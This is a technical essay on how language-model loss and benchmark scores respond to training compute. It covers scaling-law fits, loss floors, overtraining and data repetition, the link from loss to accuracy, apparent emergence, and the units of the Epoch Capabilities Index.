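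Both of those fits describe the same experiments with the same equation, and other evidence suggests a wider range. *Ambiguous Fits* extends curves fitted to four real sets of training runs to 300 times the largest run. Curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard search's fit differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they required for a given loss. Part of this spread arises because the standard search missed the best fit, leaving errors 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. In the paper's synthetic example, however, even near-perfect optimisation can leave a gap of a factor of about 75.

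The choice of equation can even remove the irreducible loss. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits two equations to 117 training runs on program code. The Chinchilla equation gives an irreducible loss of 0.22. The Farseer equation, whose data exponent varies with model size, gives zero and fits slightly better, with an average error of 0.82 percent compared with 1.03 percent for Chinchilla. Without an irreducible loss, the elasticity of the whole loss need not shrink towards zero as compute grows.

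Released models at least give an upper bound on E, because the irreducible loss on a text cannot be higher than the lowest loss any model has reached on it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses this bound. Its best reference model, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638 bits per byte on the test text, and an extrapolation from several released models put E at 0.593. The reducible share of Kimi-K2-Base's loss would then be 7 percent. With γ = 0.178, its elasticity of total loss would be about −0.012, or closer to zero if the true E were closer to 0.638. The extrapolation mixes models with different recipes, so 0.593 is only a working value.

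### Is the exponent itself constant?

So far γ has been a fixed number. The most direct challenge comes from Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, a paper mainly about optimisers, the rules that turn a model's errors into parameter updates. They trained transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters on web text, with 20 tokens per parameter, using roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ to 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They then fitted a broken power law, which adds a second power-law term:

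L = a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f)

Here a is the floor, c governs the steep early improvement, and f governs the slow later one. In the paper's discussion, c is about 0.115 and f is about 0.032. If we take these values at face value, the exponent falls by more than two thirds as models grow.

One reason not to use these numbers in place of γ is that the evidence for a break depends on how one counts compute. When Ferbach and colleagues leave out embeddings, the exponents for the standard optimiser are 0.125 and 0.034, but a single power law with a floor fits as well as the broken law (both have an R² of 0.9998). When they include the vocabulary layer, the exponents become 0.211 and 0.030, and the broken law fits clearly better. The break is therefore weak evidence that learning itself slows down.

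The other reason is that the exponents describe different quantities. The floor in the broken law is only 0.106 nats, and at the largest model the slow term makes up about 90 percent of the total loss, so the exponent of 0.03 is close to an elasticity of total loss. The comparable figure from the replication is −0.038 at 10²¹ FLOP, not −0.178.

Calculating the elasticity from each curve makes the comparison fair:

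| Fit | Floor (nats) | Elasticity of total loss at 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Elasticity of total loss at 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferbach and colleagues, broken law | 0.11 | −0.038 | −0.030 |
| Ferbach and colleagues, single law | 1.04 | −0.043 | −0.030 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | −0.039 | −0.009 |

At the largest scale that Ferbach and colleagues tested, the three curves nearly agree, although their exponents look entirely different. At 10²⁵ FLOP the broken and single laws still agree, but both give more than three times the replication's elasticity. This gap comes mostly from the floor, and the break makes almost no difference to it. Results from models this small do not determine the floor precisely, and the single law's exponent rises from 0.048 to 0.074 as Ferbach and colleagues loosen the limit on its floor. The higher elasticities are therefore not strong evidence about the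 elasticity at 10²⁵ FLOP.

They also provide the best evidence for a constant exponent. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 included a graph of loss on the company's internal code for models spanning about ten orders of magnitude of compute. Ferbach and colleagues read the points off the graph and found that a single power law with an exponent of 0.120 and a floor fits them almost perfectly. Without a floor, the fit is visibly worse. The range of compute is far wider than in the other studies here, but the graph covers only one company's models on one kind of text, and OpenAI did not publish the underlying numbers.

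The Chinchilla data are consistent with more than one exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits a small neural network to the reconstructed runs, without assuming any particular equation. The network predicts runs left out of the fit with almost half the squared error of the Chinchilla equation, and its frontier has an exponent of 0.16 instead of 0.178. Fitting a separate curve for each model size gives data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, whereas the Chinchilla equation assumes one value for all sizes.

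An interaction between model size and data does not by itself make γ vary. *Skaling*, for example, raises the sum of the two Chinchilla penalties to a power k. The best division of compute still minimises that sum, so reducible loss on the frontier is still a single power law, with exponent kαβ/(α+β).

The hardest test is predicting much larger runs. Delphi is a suite of 88 runs that share one recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) fits the Chinchilla equation to the 81 runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and tests it on the seven runs between 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOP. The average error is 0.149 nats, almost as much as loss on the replication's frontier falls between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. A forecast by the team that trained Delphi missed by only 0.018 nats, so loss at large scale was predictable for this recipe, but not with a routine Chinchilla fit. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) also finds that the compute-to-loss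 law becomes inaccurate on Delphi when enough of the larger models are held out for testing.

A constant γ of 0.16 to 0.18 is a reasonable approximation for growth accounting with a Chinchilla-style recipe, within the range of the data. At the scale of today's largest models, the estimated loss floor is a bigger source of error than any break in the exponent these studies have found.

### Models trained off the frontier

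The frontier formula assumes a compute-optimal split between parameters and data, but many developers deliberately avoid that split. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) gives the example of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens when about 200 billion would have been compute-optimal.

For such a model, the elasticity depends on where the next unit of compute goes. Since log C is the sum of log N, log D and a constant, the Chinchilla equation gives a separate return for each route:

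fall in loss per unit of log compute, through parameters = αA / N^α

fall in loss per unit of log compute, through data = βB / D^β

An increase of one unit in log compute multiplies compute by about 2.7. The two returns both equal γ(L − E) on the frontier but differ away from it. The next table applies the replication's constants to a run with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

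| Where extra compute goes | Fall in loss per unit of log compute (nats) | Elasticity of total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 0.012 | −0.006 |
| Parameters only | 0.060 | −0.030 |
| Both, at a constant ratio | 0.036 | −0.018 |
| Compute-optimal model with the same compute | 0.027 | −0.014 |

The model has already gained most of the benefit of more data, so adding data lowers its loss only slightly. Adding parameters lowers it five times as much. For the same compute, the optimal model would have about 81 billion parameters and train on 1.5 trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 1.97 nats instead of 2.02. A compute-optimal run could reach 2.02 with less than a fifth of the compute.

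Overtraining does not always lower the elasticity. If both inputs grow at a constant ratio, an overtrained model gains more per unit of log compute than the compute-optimal one because it has more reducible loss left. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) derives the general rule that the penalty for dividing compute badly depends only on the ratio of actual to optimal model size. If a developer always builds models a tenth of the optimal size, reducible loss is about 36 percent higher at every scale and γ is unchanged.

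The elasticity falls when the model's size stays fixed and the data grow, as tends to happen with models meant for a particular kind of hardware. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) reports that Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 used 8.6 times as much compute, and nearly all of the increase came from more data. With the recipe fixed, the replication's equation predicts that loss falls by 0.043 nats between the two models. Compute-optimal models at the same two budgets would differ by 0.071 nats, so applying the frontier elasticity to this pair would overstate the effect of compute.

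The figure of 0.012 is probably too high. It comes from applying the Chinchilla equation to 30 times more text than any of the original runs used, and the equation is least accurate when parameters and data are badly out of balance. Skaling found that, across its grid, increasing parameters and data together consistently lowers loss by more than the separate penalties imply. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in the errors of a Chinchilla fit: extra data helps large models more, and small models less, than the equation predicts. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens is small for its data, so the equation probably overstates how much more data would help it. Adding overtrained runs to the fit would help, since *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) finds that laws fitted only to compute-optimal runs predict overtrained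 ones poorly.

### When the text runs out

The frontier formula also assumes that fresh text is always available. If it is not, the elasticity is still the same for a small increase in compute, because a developer on the frontier can put the extra compute into parameters and lose nothing. Larger increases lower the loss by less than the formula predicts. At 10²¹ FLOP, the replication's optimum is 2.8 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens. Raising compute a hundredfold along the frontier lowers the loss by 0.27 nats. Raising it a hundredfold with the same 60 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.20 nats, and no amount of compute could bring it below 2.06 without more data, although E is 1.82.

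Developers can instead train on the same text several times. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain an earlier formula by Muennighoff and colleagues, which replaces the number of tokens with an effective number:

D_eff = U·(1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of extra passes over them, and R* a fitted constant. Training on one more repeated token adds e^(−R/R*) times as much effective data as training on a fresh one. With an illustrative R* of 15, a repeated token is worth 82 percent of a fresh one after four passes in total and 37 percent after sixteen. In this formula, the return to repetition falls towards zero but never becomes negative.

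Lovelace and colleagues found that it does become negative. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. Loss rose after many repetitions, and sooner in larger models, because the models began to memorise the text. Their simplest law counts every repeated token as fresh and adds a penalty of P·R·N/U, where P is a fitted constant. If a developer spends extra compute only on more passes, the slope of loss becomes

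dL / d log C = −βB / D^β + P·(1 + R)·N / U

The first term shrinks with every pass and the second grows. The elasticity is zero where they cancel, and beyond that point more compute makes the model worse.

A test in the same paper shows that the sign of the elasticity can depend on which scaling law is used to choose the model size and number of passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained models on 500 million unique tokens, using the sizes and passes predicted to be best at 10¹⁹ and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Under the Chinchilla law, which counts repeated text as new, the model went from 390 million parameters and 8 passes to 700 million and 10, and perplexity rose from 18.95 to 20.44, an elasticity of about +0.11. Under their own law, it went from 700 million parameters and 5 passes to 2.2 billion and 3, and perplexity fell from 18.48 to 17.73, an elasticity of about −0.06. These are single runs of small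 models, so the exact values mean little.

The size of the penalty depends on the training recipe and on which loss a study records. Strong weight decay, which keeps pulling parameters towards zero during training, reduced the penalty by about 70 percent. Lovelace and colleagues use the loss at the end of training. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, use the lowest loss reached at any point, which is the loss a developer would get by stopping there. Extra passes over the data then cannot make the recorded loss worse, but a model that is too large for its data still can. In their law, each amount of unique text has its own best model size and its own loss floor, which lies above E and falls towards E as the amount of text grows.

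For a developer with a fixed stock of text, the loss falls towards this higher floor, so the elasticity shrinks sooner than the frontier formula implies. The usual compute elasticity therefore includes the effect of a growing supply of text. Growth accounting that treats unique data as a separate input requires the elasticity with that data held fixed.

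## Carrying the elasticity from loss to benchmark scores

A benchmark score usually follows an S-shaped curve as loss falls. Its compute elasticity is therefore small for weak models, larger in the middle of the curve and small again for strong models, even if the frontier exponent stays constant. In the example below, one benchmark's elasticity varies more than tenfold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

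### The two-stage method

Most attempts to predict benchmark scores from training compute have two stages. The first is a scaling law that predicts loss from compute. The second is a curve that predicts accuracy from loss, fitted to models with measured loss and accuracy. The loss can be the ordinary loss on general text, as in the previous sections, or the task loss, which is the model's loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions. Task loss is more closely related to the score, but using it requires a separate scaling law for each benchmark.

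If accuracy is a function of loss, Y = f(L), the chain rule gives

elasticity of Y to C = [f′(L)·L / Y] × [−γ(L − E) / L] = −f′(L)·γ(L − E) / Y

Since L cancels, the elasticity depends on the slope of the accuracy curve, the reducible loss that remains and the score itself.

The usual choice for f is a logistic curve, built from σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1. This shape suits a multiple-choice test. A weak model guesses, so small reductions in its loss do not raise its score. As loss falls further, the model starts to get the easier questions right, then most of them, until only a few hard ones are left.

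### A worked example

Take an invented benchmark with four choices per question, where guessing scores 25 percent:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75·σ(15(2.05 − L))

A model with a loss of 2.05 nats is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and the 15 sets how steep the curve is. Combining this with the frontier from the Chinchilla replication gives the following:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Accuracy | Elasticity of accuracy to loss | Elasticity of loss to compute | Elasticity of accuracy to compute |
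|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 27% | −2.0 | −0.038 | 0.08 |
| 10²² | 40% | −9.7 | −0.027 | 0.26 |
| 10²³ | 68% | −8.3 | −0.019 | 0.16 |
| 10²⁴ | 85% | −4.2 | −0.013 | 0.06 |
| 10²⁵ | 92% | −2.3 | −0.009 | 0.02 |

At 10²¹ FLOP the model is barely better than guessing, and the accuracy curve is almost flat. The elasticity peaks at about 0.26 just above 10²² FLOP, where accuracy is near 43 percent. It then falls for three reasons: the curve flattens again, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less because less reducible loss remains, and each point gained is a smaller percentage of the score. Successive tenfold increases in compute raise accuracy by 14, 27, 17 and then 7 points.

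The accuracy ceiling in this example is 97.8 percent, which the formula gives at a loss of 1.817 nats. Loss cannot fall below that value on this frontier.

Small errors in the curve's position can change the elasticity substantially. Moving the midpoint from 2.05 to 2.00 nats halves the elasticity at 10²¹ FLOP, from 0.08 to 0.04, and raises it at 10²⁵ FLOP from 0.021 to 0.037.

The hump also depends on using accuracy as the output. The next table shows the same models with other outputs. Chance-corrected accuracy is the model's improvement over guessing, divided by the improvement a perfect score would represent. The odds are chance-corrected accuracy divided by one minus chance-corrected accuracy.

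| Training compute (FLOP) | Elasticity of accuracy | Elasticity of chance-corrected accuracy | Elasticity of error rate | Elasticity of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.08 | 1.28 | −0.03 | 1.31 |
| 10²² | 0.26 | 0.69 | −0.18 | 0.87 |
| 10²³ | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.33 | 0.57 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.30 | 0.38 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.22 | 0.25 |

Subtracting chance from accuracy removes the rising half of the hump in its elasticity. At 10²¹ FLOP the model scores only 1.6 points above guessing, so a small improvement is a large percentage of that margin. The elasticity of the error rate still has a hump, but it peaks at higher compute and declines slowly. At 10²⁵ FLOP the error rate responds to compute about eleven times as strongly as accuracy does, although both are calculated from the same answers.

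Odds corrected for guessing behave most simply. Their logarithm is 15(2.05 − L), which is linear in loss, so their elasticity is 15γ(L − E) and falls by about a third with every tenfold increase in compute. The elasticity of the ordinary odds, accuracy divided by error rate, instead rises and then falls, with values of 0.10, 0.44, 0.48, 0.36 and 0.25.

### Published curves from compute to accuracy

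*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) relates the average error rate on 17 tasks to the loss on C4, a large set of web pages. It uses 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three collections of text. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses task loss instead of C4 loss. It uses 16 small "ladder" models to forecast the scores of two much larger ones on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fits a curve from compute to accuracy without using loss.

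| Study | Equation for the score | Largest model forecast | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | error rate = u − v·e^(−wL) | 6.9 billion parameters, 138 billion tokens | 0.05 to 2.9 percent of the average error rate; 2 to 82 percent on single tasks |
| Bhagia and colleagues | accuracy = b + a·σ(s(L₀ − task loss)) | 13 billion parameters, 5 trillion tokens | 4.2 points on average; under 2 points on four of eight tasks |
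| Krajewski and colleagues | −log Q = A / C^α, where Q is accuracy corrected for chance | 17 billion parameters, 350 billion tokens | 2.0 percent of the score in one comparison, 4.7 percent in another |

In Gadre and colleagues' equation, u is the error rate of a very weak model, and v and w are fitted constants. Accuracy rises at an increasing rate as loss falls, until loss reaches its floor, so the curve is shaped like the lower part of an S. The elasticity of accuracy is w(u − error rate)·γ(L − E) / accuracy.

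The most impressive result in the table, an error of 0.05 percent, is partly luck. It comes from the models trained on one of the three collections, and the same method was off by 2.9 percent on another. When Gadre and colleagues left a single 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second stage, the error rose from 0.05 to 10.6 percent. They also averaged only the tasks on which at least one 154-million-parameter model scored ten points above chance, which excluded the benchmarks where models were still performing at chance.

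For the ladder models, the second stage was more accurate than the first. Given the true task loss of the two large models, the logistic curve missed their accuracy by 3.7 and 3.5 percent on average, while the first stage missed their task loss by 5.2 and 6.6 percent. Forecasting errors tended to be largest on the benchmarks whose loss fluctuated most between a small model's last few checkpoints (saved versions). Loss on general text sometimes worked better as the intermediate step than loss on the benchmark's own answers. Using C4 loss reduced the relative error for the 7-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, from about 17 percent to 1.4 percent.

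Meta used a similar procedure to forecast the benchmark performance of its largest Llama 3 model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It first fitted a straight line relating training compute to task loss, using models trained with up to 10²² FLOP. It then fitted a logistic curve relating task loss to accuracy, with ARC Challenge as the published example. For this second step, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute. They extend the curve towards stronger models, but they had a different mix of training text and a different tokenizer, so the single curve covers models trained in two different ways.

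### With or without the loss in the middle

The direct law makes the elasticity very easy to calculate. Differentiating −log Q = A / C^α gives

elasticity of Q to C = α·(−log Q)

The elasticity depends only on the exponent α and the current chance-corrected score. It is 2.3α at a score of 10 percent, 0.69α at 50 percent, and 0.11α at 90 percent.

Krajewski and colleagues compared the direct law with two-stage methods on their own models. They fitted every method to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The direct law's average error was 2.0 percent, compared with 6.4 percent for a two-stage method with a logistic curve and 6.7 percent for one with a straight line. They attribute the gap to the second stage magnifying any error in the first. Across all twelve benchmarks, the direct law's error averaged 4.7 percent and ranged from 0.6 percent on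 an easy science quiz to 13 percent on programming problems.

Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with an average error of more than 30 points when they predicted accuracy from model size and data in a single step. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. The larger target model used about 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder model, a far longer extrapolation than the factor of 6.7 in the direct-law experiment. The main direct law also holds the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20, whereas the ladder experiment included heavily overtrained models. But a version of the direct law with separate terms for parameters and data predicted held-out runs across different ratios with an error of 6.4 percent, so overtraining alone does not make direct prediction fail. The longer extrapolation is the likelier cause, along with the choice of equation and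 the near-chance scores of small models. Krajewski and colleagues dropped runs that scored less than five points above guessing, and found that extrapolation becomes reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which varies by task.

The two approaches also differ near the top of the curve. With a loss floor, accuracy levels off at a value set by the floor, and the elasticity of the error rate shrinks to zero. The direct law has no floor, so near the top the error rate keeps falling by α percent for each percent of compute. (A variant allows for mislabelled questions that no model can get right.) On the invented benchmark, a direct law drawn through the scores at 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP predicts an accuracy of 94 percent at 10²⁵, compared with 92 percent on the original curve. The scores differ by only two points, but the direct law's elasticity is almost a third higher, at 0.027 instead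 of 0.021.

*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) proposes another direct law, in which performance depends on training compute and prompt length. The compute term is 1 − exp(−A(C / C₀)^α), whose elasticity is close to α while performance is low. With the paper's constants, the elasticity is between 0.2 and 0.26 at 10²³ FLOP for arithmetic, common-sense questions and translation. The law's average errors on the data used to fit it are 0.7 to 3.7 points. However, those data come from variants of only two models, whose compute differs by a factor of two, so the exponent is estimated from a very narrow range of compute. On other companies' models, the errors were mostly around five points, but one was 26.

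### Apparent emergence

An S-shaped curve can look like a sudden jump. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models could not have predicted it. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across several sciences, counts 137 such abilities in their list. In the 2022 paper's best-known graphs, performance stays near chance until about 10²² FLOP and then rises quickly. An elasticity measured on models below that point would be roughly zero and would not predict the rise.

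Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the researchers' choice of metric produces the jump. For example, exact-match scoring gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, its chance of getting all ℓ tokens of an answer right is p^ℓ. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 0.99, the exact-match score on a 20-token answer goes from almost zero to 12 percent and then to 82 percent. Since log(p^ℓ) = ℓ log p, the elasticity of p^ℓ is ℓ times the elasticity of p, so a test with 20-token answers has twenty times the elasticity of the same skill marked token by token. The formula treats the tokens as independent and equally hard, which tokens in real answers are not. Gadre and colleagues point out that the formula is a special case of their own equation, with the answer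 length in place of w.

The format of a question can have a similar effect. In one format, the evaluator computes the model's loss on each possible answer and counts the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. In another, the model sees all the answers and must name the letter of the right one. Bhagia and colleagues used the first format because it shows progress even in small models, whereas models can answer by letter only once they reach several billion parameters.

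The metric does not explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which performance improves only once pretraining loss falls below a threshold, whether or not the metric is continuous. (Pretraining is the main stage of training, on general text.) *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that metrics account for only some reported cases. It cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations during single training runs.

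Much of this dispute does not affect the elasticity of an accuracy score. Both sides accept that accuracy can respond weakly to compute over a long range and then strongly, so analysts have to estimate the slope from models in the range of interest. The two sides disagree about whether a better metric would have shown steady progress before accuracy rose. If it would, an analyst can use that metric to estimate the curve from smaller models, then convert the result to accuracy. No metric makes this possible for tasks with a real threshold.

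### Why multiple-choice scores are noisy

Another weakness of multiple-choice accuracy is that it also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four choices. If it splits the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If one wrong answer gets 0.5, the model answers incorrectly, although its loss on the correct answer is the same.

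Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced this effect through five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely models' results correlated with training compute, at every step from the probability of the correct answer to the final right-or-wrong score. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. Rescaling the probabilities to cover only the available choices reduced that share to about 40 percent, and marking the answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Using the Brier score, a smoother metric that measures the squared error of the probabilities, did not restore the lost correlation.

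These correlations describe single questions, but a benchmark averages hundreds or thousands of them. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the fluctuations do not cancel in the average, because a shift of probability between two wrong answers matters only if one of them was competing with the right one. The smooth benchmark totals in Krajewski and colleagues' experiments suggest that averaging still removes much of the noise, at least within one carefully controlled training recipe.

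### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

The broadest evidence against a stable mapping comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which reuses the models of Gadre and colleagues. Of the 46 tasks on which those models had been tested, only 18 (39 percent) showed smooth, predictable improvement. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, moved erratically, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. The most accurate forecast in this literature used the same models, but it predicted an average over 17 tasks selected for showing some signal, whereas Lourie, Hu and Cho assessed every task separately.

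The 39 percent also includes only tasks that Lourie and colleagues called predictable, meaning that the score was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They classed sudden S-shaped improvement as irregular, although a logistic second stage is designed to fit that pattern. Some of the tasks without a trend were probably too hard for models of at most 6.9 billion parameters. The count therefore understates how often a mapping from loss to score exists, though it is a fair measure of how often one is visible in small models.

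Their other findings are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to reuse a published curve. When loss was measured on C4 text, models trained on the RedPajama dataset appeared to do better at a given loss on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, than models trained on C4. Measuring loss on program code reversed the order. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell with scale in one group's results but improved steadily in the other's. The two groups had given models different numbers of answer choices.

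In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested the logistic curve on 66 tasks, using the true average loss of each later checkpoint so that only the second stage could introduce error. The curve's predictions were still off by 3.56 points on average. A small neural network given the early part of each run's scores and the loss on individual tokens had an average error of 1.99 points. Even a version of the network with no information about loss was more accurate than the logistic curve on nine of the ten main benchmarks. The logistic curve's error was about four times as high on unfamiliar families of models as on repeat runs of familiar ones.

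Part of that error may come from pooling, because Hu and colleagues fitted one logistic curve per task to models trained on 24 different datasets. Their test is therefore stronger evidence against a single curve for all datasets than against a separate curve for each one.

An average error of 3.56 points can distort an elasticity substantially, because an elasticity depends on differences between scores. In the worked example, accuracy rises by seven points between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. If the upper score were 3.6 points too low and the lower one correct, the estimated elasticity over that range would be about half its true value.

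### Equal loss and equal ability

The replies to this evidence depend on holding the training data fixed. Du and colleagues trained models of different sizes on different amounts of text, using the same corpus, tokenizer and architecture throughout. They found that models with the same pretraining loss performed equally well on a range of tasks.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, then changed these conditions one by one, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They related the loss on one text to the loss on another, or to task loss, through a shifted power law:

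task loss = E_task + m·(L − E)^κ

E_task is the irreducible task loss, and m and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer usually had a minor effect, and changing the model size, context length or optimiser settings had little or no effect. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, an architecture that processes text quite differently, also barely moved the curve.

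On the compute-optimal frontier, L − E falls as C^(−γ), so this equation implies that the reducible task loss falls as C^(−κγ). It falls faster with compute than the reducible loss on general text if κ is above 1, and more slowly if κ is below 1. But this result covers only task loss, not the step from task loss to right and wrong answers, which Schaeffer and colleagues found noisy. On ARC Challenge, the Mamba models in the experiment never did better than guessing, even though the equation described their task loss as well as it did elsewhere.

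Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, accept both bodies of evidence. They call the link between equal loss and equal ability the perplexity–capability correspondence and rely on it, but they also cite the figure of 39 percent. The two are compatible because models with the same data and the same loss can have the same abilities even if nobody can predict what abilities a lower loss will bring. An analyst can therefore measure the second stage over the range of loss that existing models cover, but has much less reason to trust the measurement beyond that range.

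The partial elasticity holds the recipe constant, so it already meets the condition that the data be fixed. In growth accounting, a better dataset changes the score at a given loss, and that change belongs in the residual. The Llama 3 procedure fits one curve to models trained on two different data mixes, so part of the curve's slope may reflect the change in data.

### Scores that a compute budget can reach after post-training

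All the curves so far describe models straight after pretraining. Developers then post-train most models to follow instructions and often to reason better. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the scores that models can reach after post-training, given their pretraining compute. They collected results on six benchmarks for about 7,000 models and fitted a logistic curve in log compute to the 98th percentile of scores, the level that only the best 2 percent of models exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that level is 83 percent on a test of following instructions and 54 percent on hard mathematics problems.

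Larger pretrained models sometimes scored below smaller ones, but the attainable score, measured as the upper boundary for post-trained models, rose consistently with compute. To test whether this boundary was stable over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted it to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two points of the intended 98 percent. The mathematics boundary kept rising from one period to the next. Coverage does not reveal when a boundary is much too high, because it cannot exceed 100 percent, but a second measure that penalises errors in both directions was also stable on the four benchmarks. Including compute improved the predictions only moderately, reducing the average coverage error from 3.6 points with a constant boundary to 2.2 points with the logistic curve.

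Pretrained models scored close to the boundary on a general-knowledge benchmark but far below it in mathematics and instruction-following, so post-training accounted for much of the attainable score in those two areas.

The slope of this boundary is also not a partial elasticity, because the models along it were trained with different recipes. Fitting each period separately limits the effect of progress over time, but developers who can afford the largest runs may still have better data and methods.

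## Choosing the units in which capability is measured

The compute elasticity of capability depends on the unit chosen for capability. In the example below, the same response to compute gives an elasticity of 0.03 if capability means points on an index, 0.62 if it means the length of task a model can finish, and 4.0 if it means the exponential of the index. No experiment can show which unit is right. But some quantities calculated from elasticities, including compute's share of capability growth, are the same in every unit.

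### What a new unit does to an elasticity

Suppose an analyst replaces Y with a new measure Z = h(Y), where h is any increasing function. Every model keeps its rank, and no model has changed. The chain rule gives

elasticity of Z to C = λ × elasticity of Y to C, where λ = h′(Y)·Y / h(Y)

Multiplying Y by a constant gives λ = 1, so measuring time in hours instead of minutes doesn't change the elasticity. Squaring Y gives λ = 2, which doubles the elasticity. Adding a constant c to Y gives λ = Y / (Y + c), which changes the elasticity most for weak models. Exponentiating Y gives λ = Y, so the elasticity of e^Y is the rise in Y per unit of log compute.

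Since capability has no natural zero or unit, nothing rules out any of these changes.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability Y, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope a. The expected score is

score = σ(a(Y − d))

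where σ is the logistic curve from the previous section. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, and the slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4 points. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20 to 80 percent. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13.

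A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the observed scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models. Most models had scores on only some of the tests, but the tests they had in common made it possible to place all the models on one scale.

The zero and the scale remain arbitrary because the formula depends only on the product a(Y − d). Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI shifts and stretches the fitted values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

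On the original scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Twenty public points therefore cover 0.84 original units:

public index ≈ 130 + 23.8 × (original index − 1.81)

This is only approximate, because Epoch AI has since refitted the index with more data and because the original score of 2.65 is for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, while *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives the medium setting as the anchor. The formula predicts 125.0 for GPT-4 and 129.0 for GPT-4o, close to the 126.2 and 128.8 that Epoch AI lists.

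A mistake at Anthropic shows how much the anchors matter. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic first gave the score of 130 to the wrong Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later release with the same name that scores 1.97 on the original scale. If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, the 20 points between the two models covered only 0.68 original units, and every slope in index points came out about 24 percent too high.

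### The spacing between models is also a convention

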